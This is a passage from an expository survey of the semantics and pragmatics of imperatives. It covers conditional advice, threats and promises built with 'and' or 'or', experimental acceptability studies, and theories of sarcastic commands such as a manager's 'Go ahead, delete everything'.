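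Goals are usually easier to handle because people tend to know what they want. "If you want to go to Harlem, take the A train" works much like the version with "you have to", though it can be weaker. Sæbø notes that many such imperatives imply only that the hearer *can* reach the goal this way, so there may be another way, such as a bus. He adds that when we tell people what they can do to reach a goal, we normally mean that doing it will be enough.

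This helps to explain how a sentence in the form of advice can be a warning. Take "If you want to lose your money, bet on him", said about a boxer:

1. The speaker presents betting on the boxer as a way to lose money.
2. If it is a way to lose money, then anyone who bets on him can expect to lose.
3. The hearer doesn't want to lose money, and the speaker knows it.
4. The speaker can't be trying to help the hearer lose money, so the point must be the link between betting and losing.

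The hearer therefore doesn't bet. Speakers can give the same warning with "and", as in "Bet on him and you'll lose your money", which states the bad result outright. With "if", they present the result as a goal, and the hearer has to notice that nobody would want it.

### Does the speaker have to endorse the advice?

The warning raises the question of whether someone who utters a conditional imperative must favour what it describes. Condoravdi and Lauer argued in 2017 that the speaker must, at least on the supposition that the hearer has the goal. Their evidence, which Kaufmann and Kaufmann discuss and extend, concerns replies to someone thinking of taking up semantics, in which the adviser first says what semantics requires and then draws a conclusion.

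| First sentence | Then "So don't even think about it" | Then "So yeah, do semantics" |
|---|---|---|
| "If you want to do semantics, you have to study logic." | natural | natural |
| "If you want to do semantics, study logic." | odd | odd |

Condoravdi and Lauer's argument concerns the middle column. An adviser who says "study logic" takes on the hearer's supposed goal, which implies that she has nothing against the hearer doing semantics or studying logic. If she then advises against semantics, she contradicts herself. An adviser who says "you have to study logic" only states a fact, which she can use to argue for or against doing semantics.

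Kaufmann and Kaufmann added the last column. They imagine an adviser who thinks everyone should study logic and is delighted that the hearer might take up semantics. Her preferences don't conflict, yet the imperative still sounds odd before "So yeah, do semantics". So a clash of preferences can't be the whole explanation.

They propose instead that an imperative has to help with a decision the hearer faces, by ruling out at least one option. Here the hearer is deciding whether to do semantics. The "if" clause supposes that the answer is yes, which settles the question within that supposition. The imperative can then only help with a further question, such as what to study. But "so" presents it as an argument about the original question, which it can't be. A sentence with "have to" doesn't need to help with a decision, so it can serve as a premise.

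This predicts that a different linking word should remove the oddness, and it does. An adviser can say "If you want to host the dinner, buy a bigger dining table" and then add "But I don't think it's a good idea". If the oddness came from a conflict between two preferences, changing "so" to "but" shouldn't help.

Kaufmann and Kaufmann also point out that people give instructions for outcomes they oppose. A friend can say "Don't quit your job" and continue "But if you really can't stand it anymore, do it politely at least". The second instruction is for quitting politely, which still involves the quitting that the friend has just advised against. On Condoravdi and Lauer's account, someone already committed to preferring that the hearer stay shouldn't be able to add that instruction.

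In Kaufmann and Kaufmann's view, a speaker who uses a conditional imperative endorses the step as the best one *given* the condition, which doesn't commit her to favouring either the condition or the step itself. The warning about the boxer fits this well. The hearer is deciding whether to bet on him, and supposing that the hearer wants to lose money leaves that decision open, so the imperative can address it. Condoravdi and Lauer would have to say that the speaker takes on the goal of losing the hearer's money, or that she is only pretending to help.

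Kaufmann and Kaufmann make the stronger case, although both sides rely on their own judgements about a few short dialogues. They acknowledge that Condoravdi and Lauer could add a similar requirement about decisions to their theory and keep the rest. So the result counts against one argument for treating the speaker's preference as part of the imperative's meaning, but it could be part of the meaning for other reasons.

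### What the hearer has reason to do

On any of these accounts, advice gives the hearer no more reason to act than the goal already did. Dunaway and Silk observe in *Whither Anankastics?* that people sometimes accept a conditional such as "If you want to do semantics, study logic", accept that the person has the goal, and still resist the conclusion that seems to follow, "So study logic". For example, a friend can agree that a diner wants sugar in her soup and that asking the waiter is the way to get it, but deny that she ought to ask, perhaps because the diner is diabetic.

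The same instruction can also give different people opposite reasons. A gambler who wanted to lose money would have a reason to bet on the boxer, while everyone else who believes the warning has a reason not to. The man going to Hoboken can believe everything he hears about trains to Harlem and still have no reason to board one.

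## Threats and promises made with an imperative and a statement

The warning "Bet on him and you'll lose your money" is an imperative-and-declarative sentence (IaD), in which "and" joins an imperative to a statement about what will follow. What the hearer should do depends on the outcome that the statement describes:

- **Good outcome:** "Study hard and you will pass." The hearer wants to pass, so she should study.
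- **Bad outcome:** "Ignore your homework and you will fail." The hearer doesn't want to fail, so she should do her homework.
- **Neutral outcome:** "Open the paper and you'll find misprints." The speaker is complaining about the paper and may not care whether the hearer opens it.

Each of these means roughly the same as a sentence with "if", such as "If you study hard, you will pass". The Danish linguist Otto Jespersen noticed this in the early twentieth century, and one of his examples was a line from Shakespeare's *Richard II*: "Take honor from me, and my life is done." *Imperatives Under Coordination* (Keshet and Medeiros, 2019) points out that the speaker would never say "Take honor from me!" on its own, because he badly wants to keep his honour.

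In *Conjoining imperatives and declaratives*, Starr distinguishes the three kinds by adding a second sentence that tells the hearer not to do what the imperative names, then checking whether that sentence can begin with "so" or "but".

| Sentence | "So don't …" | "But don't …" |
|---|---|---|
| "Make tortillas and I'll make chile." | odd | odd |
| "Screw up the tortillas and I'll rub a chile in your eye." | natural | odd |
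| "Make tortillas and you'll need flour." | odd | natural |

In the top row, the speaker has told the hearer to make tortillas, so any "don't" contradicts it. In the middle row, "don't screw up the tortillas" is the obvious conclusion, which suits "so" but not "but". In the bottom row, the speaker hasn't said whether to make tortillas and can add that they make a mess. Starr concludes that only the good-outcome sentence gives the instruction that its imperative seems to give.

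### Why "or" needs a bad outcome

In "Freeze or I'll shoot", the statement describes what will happen if the hearer does *not* do as the imperative says. So "Don't park there or you'll be towed" is good advice, while "Don't park there and you'll be towed" is an absurd threat to tow people who park somewhere else.

"Or" is also more restricted than "and". Franke (2005), in *Pseudo-Imperatives*, compares four sentences addressed to someone who wants the speaker's kisses and doesn't want to die:

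| Sentence | What the hearer should do |
|---|---|
| "Close the window and I will kill you." | leave it open |
| "Close the window and I will kiss you." | close it |
| "Close the window or I will kill you." | close it |
| "Close the window or I will kiss you." | unclear, the sentence is odd |

People don't hear "Close the window or I will kiss you" as a promise of a kiss for leaving the window open, even though "If you do not close the window, I will kiss you" is a natural way to make that promise.

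One possible explanation is that the promise would be a bad bargain. Franke imagines Adam saying the sentence to Eve because he wants the window left open. Eve could leave it alone, get her kiss and have Cain close the window. Franke rejected this explanation because the version with "if" would be just as bad a bargain. Van Rooij and Franke (2010), in *Promises and Threats with Conditionals and Disjunctions*, later argued that a promise with "or" is a poor commitment for someone trying to influence what the hearer does. Any such strategic explanation still has to explain why "if" is better.

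Franke's own explanation in 2005 was that an "or" sentence does two things. It gives an order and then backs it up by saying what will happen otherwise. If p is what the imperative names and q is the outcome, he writes the two kinds of sentence like this:

- **"And":** Ass(p → q). The speaker asserts that q will follow if p happens.
- **"Or":** Dir(p) & Ass(¬p → q). The speaker directs the hearer to do p, and asserts that q will follow if p doesn't happen.

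On this analysis, "Close the window or I will kiss you" orders the hearer to close the window and gives her a reason not to. People also use "or" like this without an imperative. Someone who says "I will call Jane or she will be sad" commits to calling and explains why. "I will call Jane or she will be happy" is odd unless the speaker wants Jane to be unhappy.

But a clash between the order and the reason can't be the whole explanation. Franke, in *How and How Not to Employ Discourse Relations to Account for Pseudo-Imperatives*, gives the example "It's a bad idea to invite Jason, or we'll have more beer for ourselves". Having more beer is a reason not to invite Jason, so the two halves agree, yet the sentence is still odd. Some "or" sentences, such as "Speak at least six different languages or you are not a cosmopolitan", also don't order anyone to do anything. Franke therefore dropped the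 order from his analysis. In his later view, "A or P" says that A is necessary because otherwise P would come about, and P is something to avoid. The first half sets the topic, and the second half can be relevant to it only by giving a reason for A.

This account describes the pattern well but partly restates it, because it builds the requirement for a bad outcome into the relation that "or" expresses. Eckardt (2011) connects the requirement to how commands work in general in *Imperatives as Future Plans*. She takes "Freeze! or I'll shoot you" to lay out all the hearer's options, to freeze or be shot. A plain command leaves the hearer to fill in the second option. Someone who hears "Remove your car!" may think of a parking ticket, and someone who hears "Take a cookie!" can think of nothing worse than going without one. In each case, the speaker assumes that the hearer would rather do what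 the imperative says than face the alternative. This assumption fails when the alternative is a kiss that the hearer wants. Eckardt's account also explains why speakers can so easily add "or" to an ordinary command, since they are only stating a reason that the command left unsaid.

### Whether a threat contains an order

Threats with "and" are harder to explain, because they seem to contain an order to do what the speaker wants to prevent. The linguist Johan van der Auwera proposed in 1986 that the speaker does give this order, and that the hearer reverses it after noticing the bad outcome. Franke replies that the reversal should also work across two sentences, but "Close the window. If you close the window, I will kill you" sounds incoherent.

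Billy Clark, working in relevance theory, proposed in 1993 that the imperative in a threat presents the action as desirable to the hearer, not the speaker. "Come one step closer and I'll shoot" would then roughly mean that the hearer may want to come closer, and that the speaker will shoot if he does so. This analysis works for an attacker who is trying to get closer, but not for "Screw up the tortillas and I'll rub a chile in your eye", because the cook doesn't want to ruin the tortillas either.

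Chung-hye Han thought that English IaDs contain a defective imperative. In her theory, an ordinary imperative has one grammatical feature that marks the action as not yet real and another that makes the sentence a directive. The imperative in an IaD has only the first, whether the outcome is good or bad, while the imperative before "or" has both. She based this on her judgment that IaDs, unlike ordinary imperatives, sound wrong with a subject such as "everybody", as in "Everybody come to the party and she will be happy", or with an emphatic "do". Franke objects that a missing directive feature doesn't explain why "everybody" should sound wrong. He adds that "Do put the light on or you cannot see what you are doing" seems just as odd as the version with "and", although Han's theory treats the two differently.

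Benjamin Russell disagreed in 2007. He argued that the first clause of an imperative-and-declarative sentence (IaD) accepts a subject or emphatic "do" only when the outcome is good, so good-outcome and bad-outcome IaDs must have different structures. On his view, "Study hard and you will pass" contains a true imperative, while "Ignore your homework and you will fail" contains an infinitive, which looks the same in English. This would explain why the threat contains no order. But an infinitive can't be the general explanation, because Spanish speakers use a verb that is clearly imperative in the equivalent of "Eat this and you'll be dead in two hours", and German speakers do the same in similar warnings.

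For the bad-outcome sentences, Russell also relied on a kind of "and" that Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff had described in 1997 and called left-subordinating. In "You drink another can of beer and I'm leaving", it makes the first half a condition for the second, so the speaker isn't claiming that either half is true. The first half needn't contain a verb, as in "One more word, and you're grounded". This kind of threat therefore doesn't require an imperative, since English speakers can turn many kinds of phrase into a condition by adding "and" and a consequence.

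Starr uses this kind of "and" but keeps the imperative intact. He treats the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to the state of a conversation. That state, s, has two parts: r, the preferences in force, and d, the possibilities under discussion. An ordinary imperative changes both. "Make tortillas" adds a preference for making tortillas, and it also brings up the possibility that the hearer makes them, so that "I'll make chile" can mean "I'll make chile if you do". If s[A] is the state that results from saying A, the two kinds of "and" work like this:

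- **Ordinary "and":** s[A and B] = (s[A])[B]. A changes both parts of the state, and then B applies to the result.
- **Subordinating "and":** s[A and B] = ⟨r, d[A]⟩[B]. A changes only the possibilities under discussion, and then B applies.

The threat about the tortillas then works as follows:

1. Both people take it for granted that the cook would rather not have chile in his eye.
2. "Screw up the tortillas" brings up the possibility that he ruins them, but doesn't add a preference for it.
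3. "I'll rub a chile in your eye" applies to that possibility, so it rules out a future in which he ruins the tortillas and his eye is fine.
4. In every remaining future in which his eye is fine, the tortillas are fine too.
5. The preference from step 1 therefore gives him a reason not to ruin them.

This explains why it is natural to add "So don't screw up the tortillas". With "Make tortillas and you'll need flour", nobody is assumed to mind needing flour, so no preference follows. The theory requires a second meaning for "and", though Culicover and Jackendoff's examples suggest that English needs one anyway. Starr doesn't explain why emphatic "do" makes a threat sound worse.

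### Force over the whole sentence

Keshet and Medeiros keep one meaning for "and" and argue that a threat does direct the hearer to do something. They say the imperative's force can apply to the first half of the sentence alone, so that the speaker gives an ordinary instruction and then adds a statement. It can also apply to the whole sentence, and the instruction is then whatever the hearer should conclude from it. In the second case, the speaker of "Take honor from me, and my life is done" is in effect pleading with the hearer not to take his honour.

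They adapt Kaufmann's theory, in which an imperative contains a hidden "must" and has to help with a decision that the hearer faces. A simple imperative does this directly. The sentence "Take the A train and you won't be there until after dark" does it indirectly:

1. The hearer is deciding how to get to Harlem.
2. The sentence as a whole means that if he takes the A train, he will arrive after dark. The hidden word here is more like "will" than "must".
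3. He wants to arrive in daylight, and the speaker knows this.
4. The sentence therefore rules out the A train, so the speaker has directed him not to take it.

A simple imperative can't give this kind of indirect direction. Nobody would answer the question "What should I wear tonight?" with "Be cold in just a T-shirt!" to mean that a T-shirt won't be warm enough. Keshet and Medeiros explain that speakers can leave out "will" in this way only in a conditional sentence, and a simple imperative isn't one.

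Sometimes the speaker is telling the listener to do something other than the action in the imperative. In one example, a bank robber fears that a security camera has filmed him and asks whether he has to leave right away. His partner can tell him "Be on even one frame of that tape, and the police will be after you". The robber can't change what is on the tape, but he can leave town, which is what his partner is telling him to do. In "Know anyone involved in the case, and you are obligated to recuse yourself", the second half contains the direction, which is to recuse yourself.

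Threats such as "Ignore your homework and you will fail" were one of von Fintel and Iatridou's reasons for leaving endorsement out of the imperative's meaning. If Keshet and Medeiros are right, von Fintel and Iatridou looked for the imperative's force in the wrong place. A teacher who makes this threat wants the student to do the homework. Starr's theory also weakens the argument against endorsement, because it holds that the subordinating "and" in a threat stops the imperative from adding its usual preference.

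Sentences that are neither threats nor promises are the hardest for Keshet and Medeiros to explain, because they claim that every imperative has directive force. They suggest that "Open the paper and you'll find misprints" can be a weak dare to someone who doubts that standards have fallen. That is plausible when the listener has doubts, but people also say such things to friends who already agree.

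Keshet and Medeiros deal with some other sentences by denying that they contain imperatives. The clearest case is "Buy myself a few pretty clothes and you act like you'd been robbed", where "myself" shows that the missing subject isn't "you". "Get a few gray hairs, and management starts talking retirement" is less clear. They exclude it because "Anyone get a few gray hairs, and management starts talking retirement" sounds wrong, and because the German and Spanish speakers they consulted avoided imperatives when translating similar sentences. But they accept that the sentence sounds better when an older actor is advising colleagues to dye their hair. If a sentence counts as an imperative only when it gives some direction, the claim that all imperatives give direction risks being true by definition. Their formal tests reduce this risk, but for sentences like this one the tests depend on the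 judgements of a few people.

### Two experiments

Han and Russell had disagreed about which sentences sound acceptable, so Scontras and Gibson (2011), in *A quantitative investigation of the imperative-and-declarative construction in English*, asked a large number of people. They wrote 24 short scenes, each with eight versions of a final sentence. In one scene, a nutritionist is talking to the family of Mary, a client who needs to lose weight. The good-outcome versions were:

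- **Plain:** "Encourage Mary and she will lose weight."
- **With emphatic "do":** "Do encourage Mary and she will lose weight."
- **With a subject:** "Everyone encourage Mary and she will lose weight."
- **With "if":** "If everyone encourages Mary she will lose weight."

The bad-outcome versions had "discourage" and "gain weight" instead. Participants recruited online rated how natural each sentence sounded in its scene, from 1 to 5, and answered questions to check that they had understood it. The analysis covered 132 native speakers. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply roughly these average ratings:

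| | Plain | With "everyone" | With "do" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 4.08 | 3.99 | 3.26 |
| Bad outcome | 3.30 | 2.29 | 2.10 |

Adding "everyone" did not significantly change the ratings of the good-outcome sentences, but it lowered those of the bad-outcome sentences by a further 0.92 points. Emphatic "do" lowered the ratings of both kinds, and the drop was 0.38 points larger for the bad-outcome sentences. The researchers found the same effects in two follow-up experiments.

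These results favour Russell's judgements over Han's. They also suggest why Han thought "do" was equally bad everywhere. In a separate study of simple imperatives, 60 people rated sentences like "Encourage Mary" 4.39 on average, but only 3.40 when "do" came first. People therefore dislike this "do" even without a second clause, and their somewhat stronger dislike of it in threats is hard to notice by intuition alone.

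Scontras and Gibson don't think their results prove that the two kinds of IaD have different grammar. A single structure could still be right if emphasis sounds strange with a bad outcome for some other reason. The choice of subject also matters, because Scontras and Gibson tested only "everyone", and Keshet and Medeiros point out that "Anyone budge an inch and I'll shoot" is a perfectly good threat. Perhaps "everyone" at the start of an imperative sounds like a call for a group to do something, which makes it hard to hear the first half as a condition. The idea of everyone acting together isn't itself the problem, because participants had no special difficulty with "If everyone discourages Mary she will gain weight". Keshet and Medeiros argue that "do" is also acceptable in a threat if it comes after the subject, as in "Anybody do touch a phone, and I'll start shooting". Scontras and Gibson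 didn't test that word order.

Keshet and Medeiros ran their own experiment to find out whether the imperative in a threat means anything more than "if you". They wrote eight sets of four sentences, all with the verb "be", because its imperative looks different from the form used after "you". In one set, a driver is collecting a friend who is always late:

- **Present, statement:** "You're still upstairs right now and I'm leaving without you."
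- **Present, imperative:** "Still be upstairs right now and I'm leaving without you."
- **Future, statement:** "You're still upstairs when I pull up tonight and I'll leave without you."
- **Future, imperative:** "Still be upstairs when I pull up tonight and I'll leave without you."

The driver says the present versions on the phone after arriving, when the friend can't change where she is at that moment. The driver says the future versions in the morning, when the friend still has time to get ready. If the imperative only states a condition, then in both situations it should be as good as the version with "you're".

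The analysis covered 552 ratings from 69 people, again on a scale from 1 to 5. In the present situations, people rated the imperatives about 0.46 points below the statements (t = 2.31, p < 0.05). In the future situations, they rated the imperatives no lower than the statements. The difference between the two situations was significant (t = −3.55, p < 0.01), so people's dislike of the present imperatives wasn't just a general dislike of imperatives with "be".

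Keshet and Medeiros conclude that an IaD has to give the hearer some direction. A weaker rule, such as Jary and Kissine's, would predict the same ratings. They hold that an imperative describes something possible and not yet settled, and whether the friend is upstairs right now is settled. The bank robber example counts against this rule, because what the camera filmed is settled too. But Keshet and Medeiros rely on their own judgement of that example, and the experiment didn't include anything like it.

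The two studies rule out the simplest theory, in which every IaD has the same structure and its imperative just means "if you". Scontras and Gibson found that whether the outcome is good or bad affects what speakers can add to the first half, which this theory doesn't predict. Keshet and Medeiros found that even in threats, people sometimes reject an imperative where they accept "you're". The second finding is also a problem for Russell's infinitive account, because nothing in it stops an infinitive from describing the present. Starr's theory fits the first finding well but needs an extra restriction on what an imperative can bring up for discussion. Keshet and Medeiros can explain both findings if they are right that other subjects and other positions of "do" would have done better in Scontras and Gibson's test.

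### "Come any closer and I'll shoot"

The word "any" helps the hearer to understand "Come any closer and I'll shoot" as a conditional threat. In "Pick any flower", "any" means that the hearer can choose whichever flower she likes, but in the threat it means "even slightly", like "an inch" in "Budge an inch and I'll shoot". Words with this second meaning need a suitable setting, such as a negative sentence or an "if" clause. A simple command to approach isn't one, so "Come any closer!" is strange as an order, while "If you come any closer, I'll shoot" is fine.

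In a threat like "Come any closer and I'll shoot", the word "and" creates the conditional meaning that allows "any". The threat works just as well without an imperative, as in "You come any closer and I'll shoot", and "Even one more mistake and you're fired" works without any verb in the first half. But "any" no longer works if the speaker adds something that makes the first half a separate request, such as "will you", so "Come any closer, will you, and I'll shoot" is unacceptable.

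If "any" is left out of "Come any closer and I'll shoot", the sentence can be either a threat or a request. Keshet and Medeiros note that a photographer can say "Come closer, will you, and I'll shoot", but a gunman can't. The photographer is making a request and then announcing a picture. The gunman is stating a condition, and "will you" would turn it into a request for what he wants to prevent. Without "will you", both speakers use the same words, and the hearer has to rely on the situation, such as whether the speaker is holding a camera or a gun.

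When the first half contains "any", the hearer can tell that it isn't a separate command, but he may still need the second half to know whether the outcome will be good or bad. Franke thinks that phrases like "lift a finger" belong only in threats, and finds "Lift a finger to help her and she will survive" odd. Keshet and Medeiros disagree, and their example "Make any donation at all, and we will send you this free gift" sounds like something a real charity would write.

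Suppose he acts on the first half alone. He drops "any", hears an order to come closer and takes a step forward. He hasn't obeyed the gunman, because the gunman never told him to approach. He has made the condition true, and the gunman has said what happens then. The sentence gives the hearer a reason to act only when he takes it as a whole:

1. If he comes closer, the gunman will shoot.
2. He doesn't want the gunman to shoot.
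3. If he stays where he is, the gunman may not shoot.
4. So he should stay where he is.

The gunman hasn't stated the third step, but Eckardt includes it in the meaning of "and" sentences like "Touch this cookie, and I will kill you". On her analysis, this sentence implies that the hearer has some chance of survival if he leaves the cookie alone. A threat works only if the hearer has such a chance, because he would have no reason to stay back if the gunman were going to shoot either way.

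In other sentences, acting on the first half alone often does no harm, so the habit may be tempting. A student who hears only "Study hard" does what the speaker wants, and so does a suspect who hears only "Freeze". Someone who is told to open the paper and does so wastes a minute. Even a gunman's "Come closer!" is normally an order when said on its own, and Franke says that he would obey it. But he would stay put if the gunman said "Come an *inch* closer!" with heavy stress on "inch", because he would take that as a threat with the second half left unsaid.

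## Sarcastic commands and dares

A gunman who shouts "Come an *inch* closer!" uses an imperative for something he wants to prevent, and leaves the hearer to infer that he will shoot. A sarcastic speaker also names something she wants to prevent, but she need not have any penalty in mind. The angry manager from the opening examples might say "Go ahead, delete everything" after her assistant deletes the wrong file for the second time. She wants him to stop, but a manager who had copied all her files to a new computer could use the same words to give him permission to clear the old one.

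Sarcasm is roughly irony aimed at someone, usually as criticism. Most theories of irony start from statements, so applying them to the manager's command takes some work.

### The opposite of a command

In Grice's account of irony, a speaker says something obviously false to convey the opposite. Sarcastic commands don't fit this account, because a command can't be true or false. This part of the theory is easy to fix. People who give orders and permissions are normally willing for the hearer to act on them, so Grice could have added a maxim against telling people to do what you don't want done. A manager who sarcastically tells her assistant to lose more files openly breaks this maxim, and the assistant understands that she disapproves of losing them.

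The listener can tell that the speaker means something else, but still has to work out what. This is harder with a sarcastic command like "Delete everything", which has several opposites, than with a sarcastic statement like "X is a fine friend", which has a fairly clear one.

| Possible opposite | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| "Don't delete everything." | deleting all the files but one |
| "Delete nothing." | leaving every file alone, even the one she wanted gone in the first place |
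| "You needn't delete everything." | anything he likes |
| "You may not delete anything until I say so." | stopping and waiting |
| "You've been careless." | nothing, since it is a complaint |

In Searle's terms, "Don't delete everything" keeps the force of her sentence and negates its content. It is the most literal opposite, but she can hardly mean that he may delete all the files but one. "You needn't delete everything" cancels the force, but it would be a strange thing to tell someone who never thought he had to. She is most likely complaining and asking him to stop, and the assistant can't work that out just by adding "not" to her sentence.

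Grice came to doubt that obvious falsehood was enough to make even a statement ironic. In *Further Notes on Logic and Conversation* (1978), he imagines two people walking past a car with a shattered window. One says that all the car's windows are intact, then explains to his baffled companion that he was ironically drawing attention to the broken one. The remark is plainly false, but it isn't ironic. Grice concluded that an ironic speaker has to express a feeling or a judgement, and added that being ironic involves pretending.

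Commands can fail in the same way. If one quiet morning the manager told an assistant with a spotless record to delete everything, he would guess that she couldn't mean it but have no idea what she did mean.

### Echoing a thought

In *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (1981), Sperber and Wilson proposed that an ironic speaker echoes a thought she attributes to someone else, rather than expressing her own, and shows that she finds it foolish or wrong. They compared this to mentioning a word instead of using it, as in "'File' has four letters", which is about the word, not a file. They later loosened the comparison, because an echo need not repeat anything anyone has said. The speaker can echo an unspoken thought, a disappointed hope or a widely shared norm.

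This explains why the remark about the car was not ironic. Nobody had suggested that its windows were intact, so there was nothing to echo. If the companion had just insisted that the neighbourhood was safe, the same remark would have been ironic.

The echoic account fits well with Wilson and Sperber's theory of imperatives, in which a speaker presents something as achievable and as desirable to someone. The assistant could reason as follows:

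1. Deleting everything isn't desirable to the manager, and she knows that he can see this.
2. He has just deleted two wrong files, which is how a person might behave if he thought that deleting files didn't matter.
3. She could be attributing that thought to him, in an exaggerated form.
4. She obviously thinks it ridiculous, so she is mocking his carelessness.
5. Someone who mocks his carelessness will want him to stop.

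In *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023) connect recognising mockery with epistemic vigilance, the abilities people use to avoid being misinformed. On their account, a hearer has to notice that an ironic statement is false or irrelevant and also recognise what the speaker thinks of it. The assistant can't check a command for truth, but he can ask whether anyone in the speaker's position would want all the files gone, and whether she seems aware that nobody would.

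Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, used a reading test to examine whether irony is an echo. If it is, readers should need something earlier in a story for the speaker to echo before they recognise a remark as ironic. On the traditional theory, an obvious falsehood should be enough. The researchers gave people anecdotes containing a remark that met the traditional standard for irony, with or without something for it to echo. The results favoured the echoic account, but they don't rule out other theories, because an earlier remark could also help readers to see what sort of person the speaker is imitating.

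The need for an echo may also explain why people criticize with ironic praise much more often than they compliment with ironic criticism. Shared norms are nearly always available to echo, so a speaker can call a disloyal friend "fine" in almost any company. Ironic criticism requires a more specific thought to echo. In an example from *Irony and relevance* (Sperber and Wilson, 1998), John reaches the semi-final of a tournament, and Mary tells Bill and Peter that John "was certainly knocked out early". The irony works if Peter had expected John to lose or Bill had hoped he would, but not if nobody had expected or wanted it.

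The manager's command may fit this pattern through the norm behind "Go ahead", although no norm favours deleting everything. People say "Go ahead" to colleagues whose judgement they trust, and colleagues are supposed to deserve that trust. So she may be echoing the trust she would like to have in him and mocking the idea that she could still have it.

Her command could therefore echo either his careless attitude or her own lost trust, and the account doesn't specify which. This flexibility makes it hard to think of an ironic remark that couldn't count as an echo of something. The semi-final example shows that the account has limits, but they are clearer for apparent blame than for a remark like hers.

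### Playing someone who would mean it

Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, took up Grice's comment about pretending. They argued that an ironic speaker pretends to be an injudicious person talking to an uninitiated audience. She intends her real hearers to see through the pretence and so discover her attitude to that person, that audience and what is said. One of their examples begins with an imperative: "Trust the Weather Bureau! See what lovely weather it is: rain, rain, rain." The speaker plays someone who can't see the rain, perhaps a forecaster, talking to people who can't see it either.

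This account suits commands because an actor can play a character who gives an order as easily as one who makes a statement. The manager plays a boss foolish enough to trust this assistant with all her files, and casts him as an assistant foolish enough to delete them. He sees that the real manager is different from that boss and concludes that she thinks only a fool would trust him. He doesn't have to find anything false in the sentence or work out its opposite.

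Clark and Gerrig thought that the echoic account couldn't explain Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), which recommends that the poor of Ireland sell their babies as food. Nobody had held that view, so Swift had no one to echo. A defender of the account can answer that Swift exaggerated a view that some people did hold, that the poor were a commodity to be managed. The manager may likewise be exaggerating the view of the assistant, who doesn't think that every file should go.

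*The pragmatics of verbal irony* (Wilson, 2006) argues against explaining irony as pretence. Pretending isn't enough for irony, because the man walking past the car could pretend not to have noticed the broken window and his remark still wouldn't be ironic. Someone who pretends to mean a sentence also ought to sound as if she means it, but ironic speakers often sound mocking.

The philosopher Gregory Currie (2008), in *Écho et feintise*, replies to Wilson by restating his version of the pretence theory, in which an ironic speaker pretends to adopt a defective perspective. She must also bring to mind a real or possible perspective as her target, and the man by the car had none. This answers the objection about the car, but it brings pretence much closer to echo, since both now require a thought for the speaker to mock.

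Popa-Wyatt (2014) combines the accounts. In her hybrid theory, the speaker echoes one thought, G, by pretending to hold another, F. G is a thought that someone really has or could have, while F may be a caricature of it. For the manager, G could be that losing a few files doesn't matter much, and F that all the files might as well be lost. This theory describes her remark best because it explains both why she names something that nobody wants and why the assistant should feel that the remark is about him.

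The hybrid theory leaves open whether sarcasm is a way of saying that someone is foolish or a way of ridiculing him. In *Irony and the Dogma of Force and Sense*, Barker and Popa-Wyatt test this with replies to a sarcastic remark about George, who is not a genius. A listener can agree that it is absurd to think George a genius and add that they shouldn't be nasty about it. But a listener who agrees by sarcastically calling George "a real genius" can't add this, because he has just been nasty. Barker and Popa-Wyatt conclude that an ironic speaker performs the ridicule rather than merely reporting that a belief is ridiculous.

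They deliberately exclude ironic orders, but the test works for those too. Someone who overhears the manager can say to the assistant, "You have been careless, but let's not be nasty about it." It would make no sense to say, "Yes, go ahead, delete everything, but let's not be nasty about it." So even a perfect translation of her command into a complaint and a request would leave something out.

### Sarcastic offers and over-polite requests

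Kumon-Nakamura, Glucksberg and Brown set out to explain irony in requests, questions and offers as well as statements in *How About Another Piece of Pie* (1995). They called their account the allusional pretense theory. As Creusere (2000), in *A developmental test of theoretical perspectives on the understanding of verbal irony*, summarises it, irony has two main features:

- **Allusion:** the remark points to an expectation, an earlier thought or utterance, or a social convention.
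- **Pragmatic insincerity:** the speaker doesn't have the attitude that someone who made such a remark would normally have.

Suppose a guest has eaten nearly all the pizza, and another guest asks, "How about another small slice?" The offer isn't false, and it has no obvious opposite. But she doesn't want him to accept, and she is alluding to the expectation that people leave some for others. The theory also covers sarcastic remarks that are true. "You sure know a lot" can be sarcastic when said to a show-off who does know a lot, because the speaker isn't sincerely complimenting him.

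The researchers tested the theory in three experiments. In the first, which used four types of speech act, participants perceived both insincerity and allusion far more often in ironic uses than in literal ones. In the second, participants took negative remarks as ironic when the expectation behind them was explicit, which agrees with what Sperber and Wilson later wrote about the semi-final. In the third, participants were more likely to take over-polite requests as ironic than under-polite ones.

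The first experiment gives good evidence that the two features accompany irony in several kinds of speech act. It is weaker evidence that they make a remark sound ironic, because people who have already recognised sarcasm will naturally say that the speaker is insincere.

The over-polite requests also show that sarcasm doesn't always cancel a request. A tenant might ask an untidy flatmate, "Would you mind terribly if I asked you to consider washing a plate at some point this year?" His politeness is insincere, but he does want the plate washed. Barker and Popa-Wyatt give an example with an imperative, in which two people sarcastically agree that a genius like George should show his talents by licking stamps, and a third joins in with "Break out the stamps!" She is mocking George, but she may well want someone to fetch the stamps so that he can start licking them.

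Compare two things that the manager might say to her assistant:

| Command | What is insincere | What he should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Go ahead, delete everything." | the permission | stop deleting |
| "Do feel free to check the file name first." | the casual, generous manner | check the file name |

She is sarcastic about the same mistakes in both cases. An assistant who recognises only the sarcasm and does the opposite of what she says will get the second case wrong.

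Creusere used the two features to study how children understand irony. *Beyond mock politeness* is a more recent corpus study of sarcastic questions. In one of its examples, the writer asks someone to choose between two answers, one that would make him a liar and one that would make him self-deluded. A question normally seeks an honest answer, but here either answer would be humiliating. None of these studies compares a sincere "Go ahead, delete everything" with a sarcastic one, so the case for applying any of the theories to such commands still depends mostly on judgements about examples.

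### Inverting the act

In *Sarcasm, Pretence, and the Semantics-Pragmatics Distinction* (2012), the philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues that sarcasm works by inversion. The speaker brings up a scale of better and worse, pretends that something belongs at one end of it, and so conveys that it belongs at the other. The inversion can apply to a whole statement or to a single word, such as "diplomat" in a remark about a tactless colleague. It can also apply to the speech act itself, which Camp calls illocutionary sarcasm.

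Her example is "Thanks for holding the door", said to someone who has let it swing shut in the speaker's face. Thanks would be appropriate if the hearer had been considerate, so by pretending to thank him, the speaker points out how far he fell short. The inversion produces an attitude opposite to gratitude, rather than an opposite statement such as that he didn't hold the door, which he already knows.

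For the manager, the account works like this:

1. "Go ahead, delete everything" gives the assistant complete freedom with her files.
2. That would be appropriate only if he had shown excellent judgement.
3. He has deleted the wrong file twice, and they both know it.
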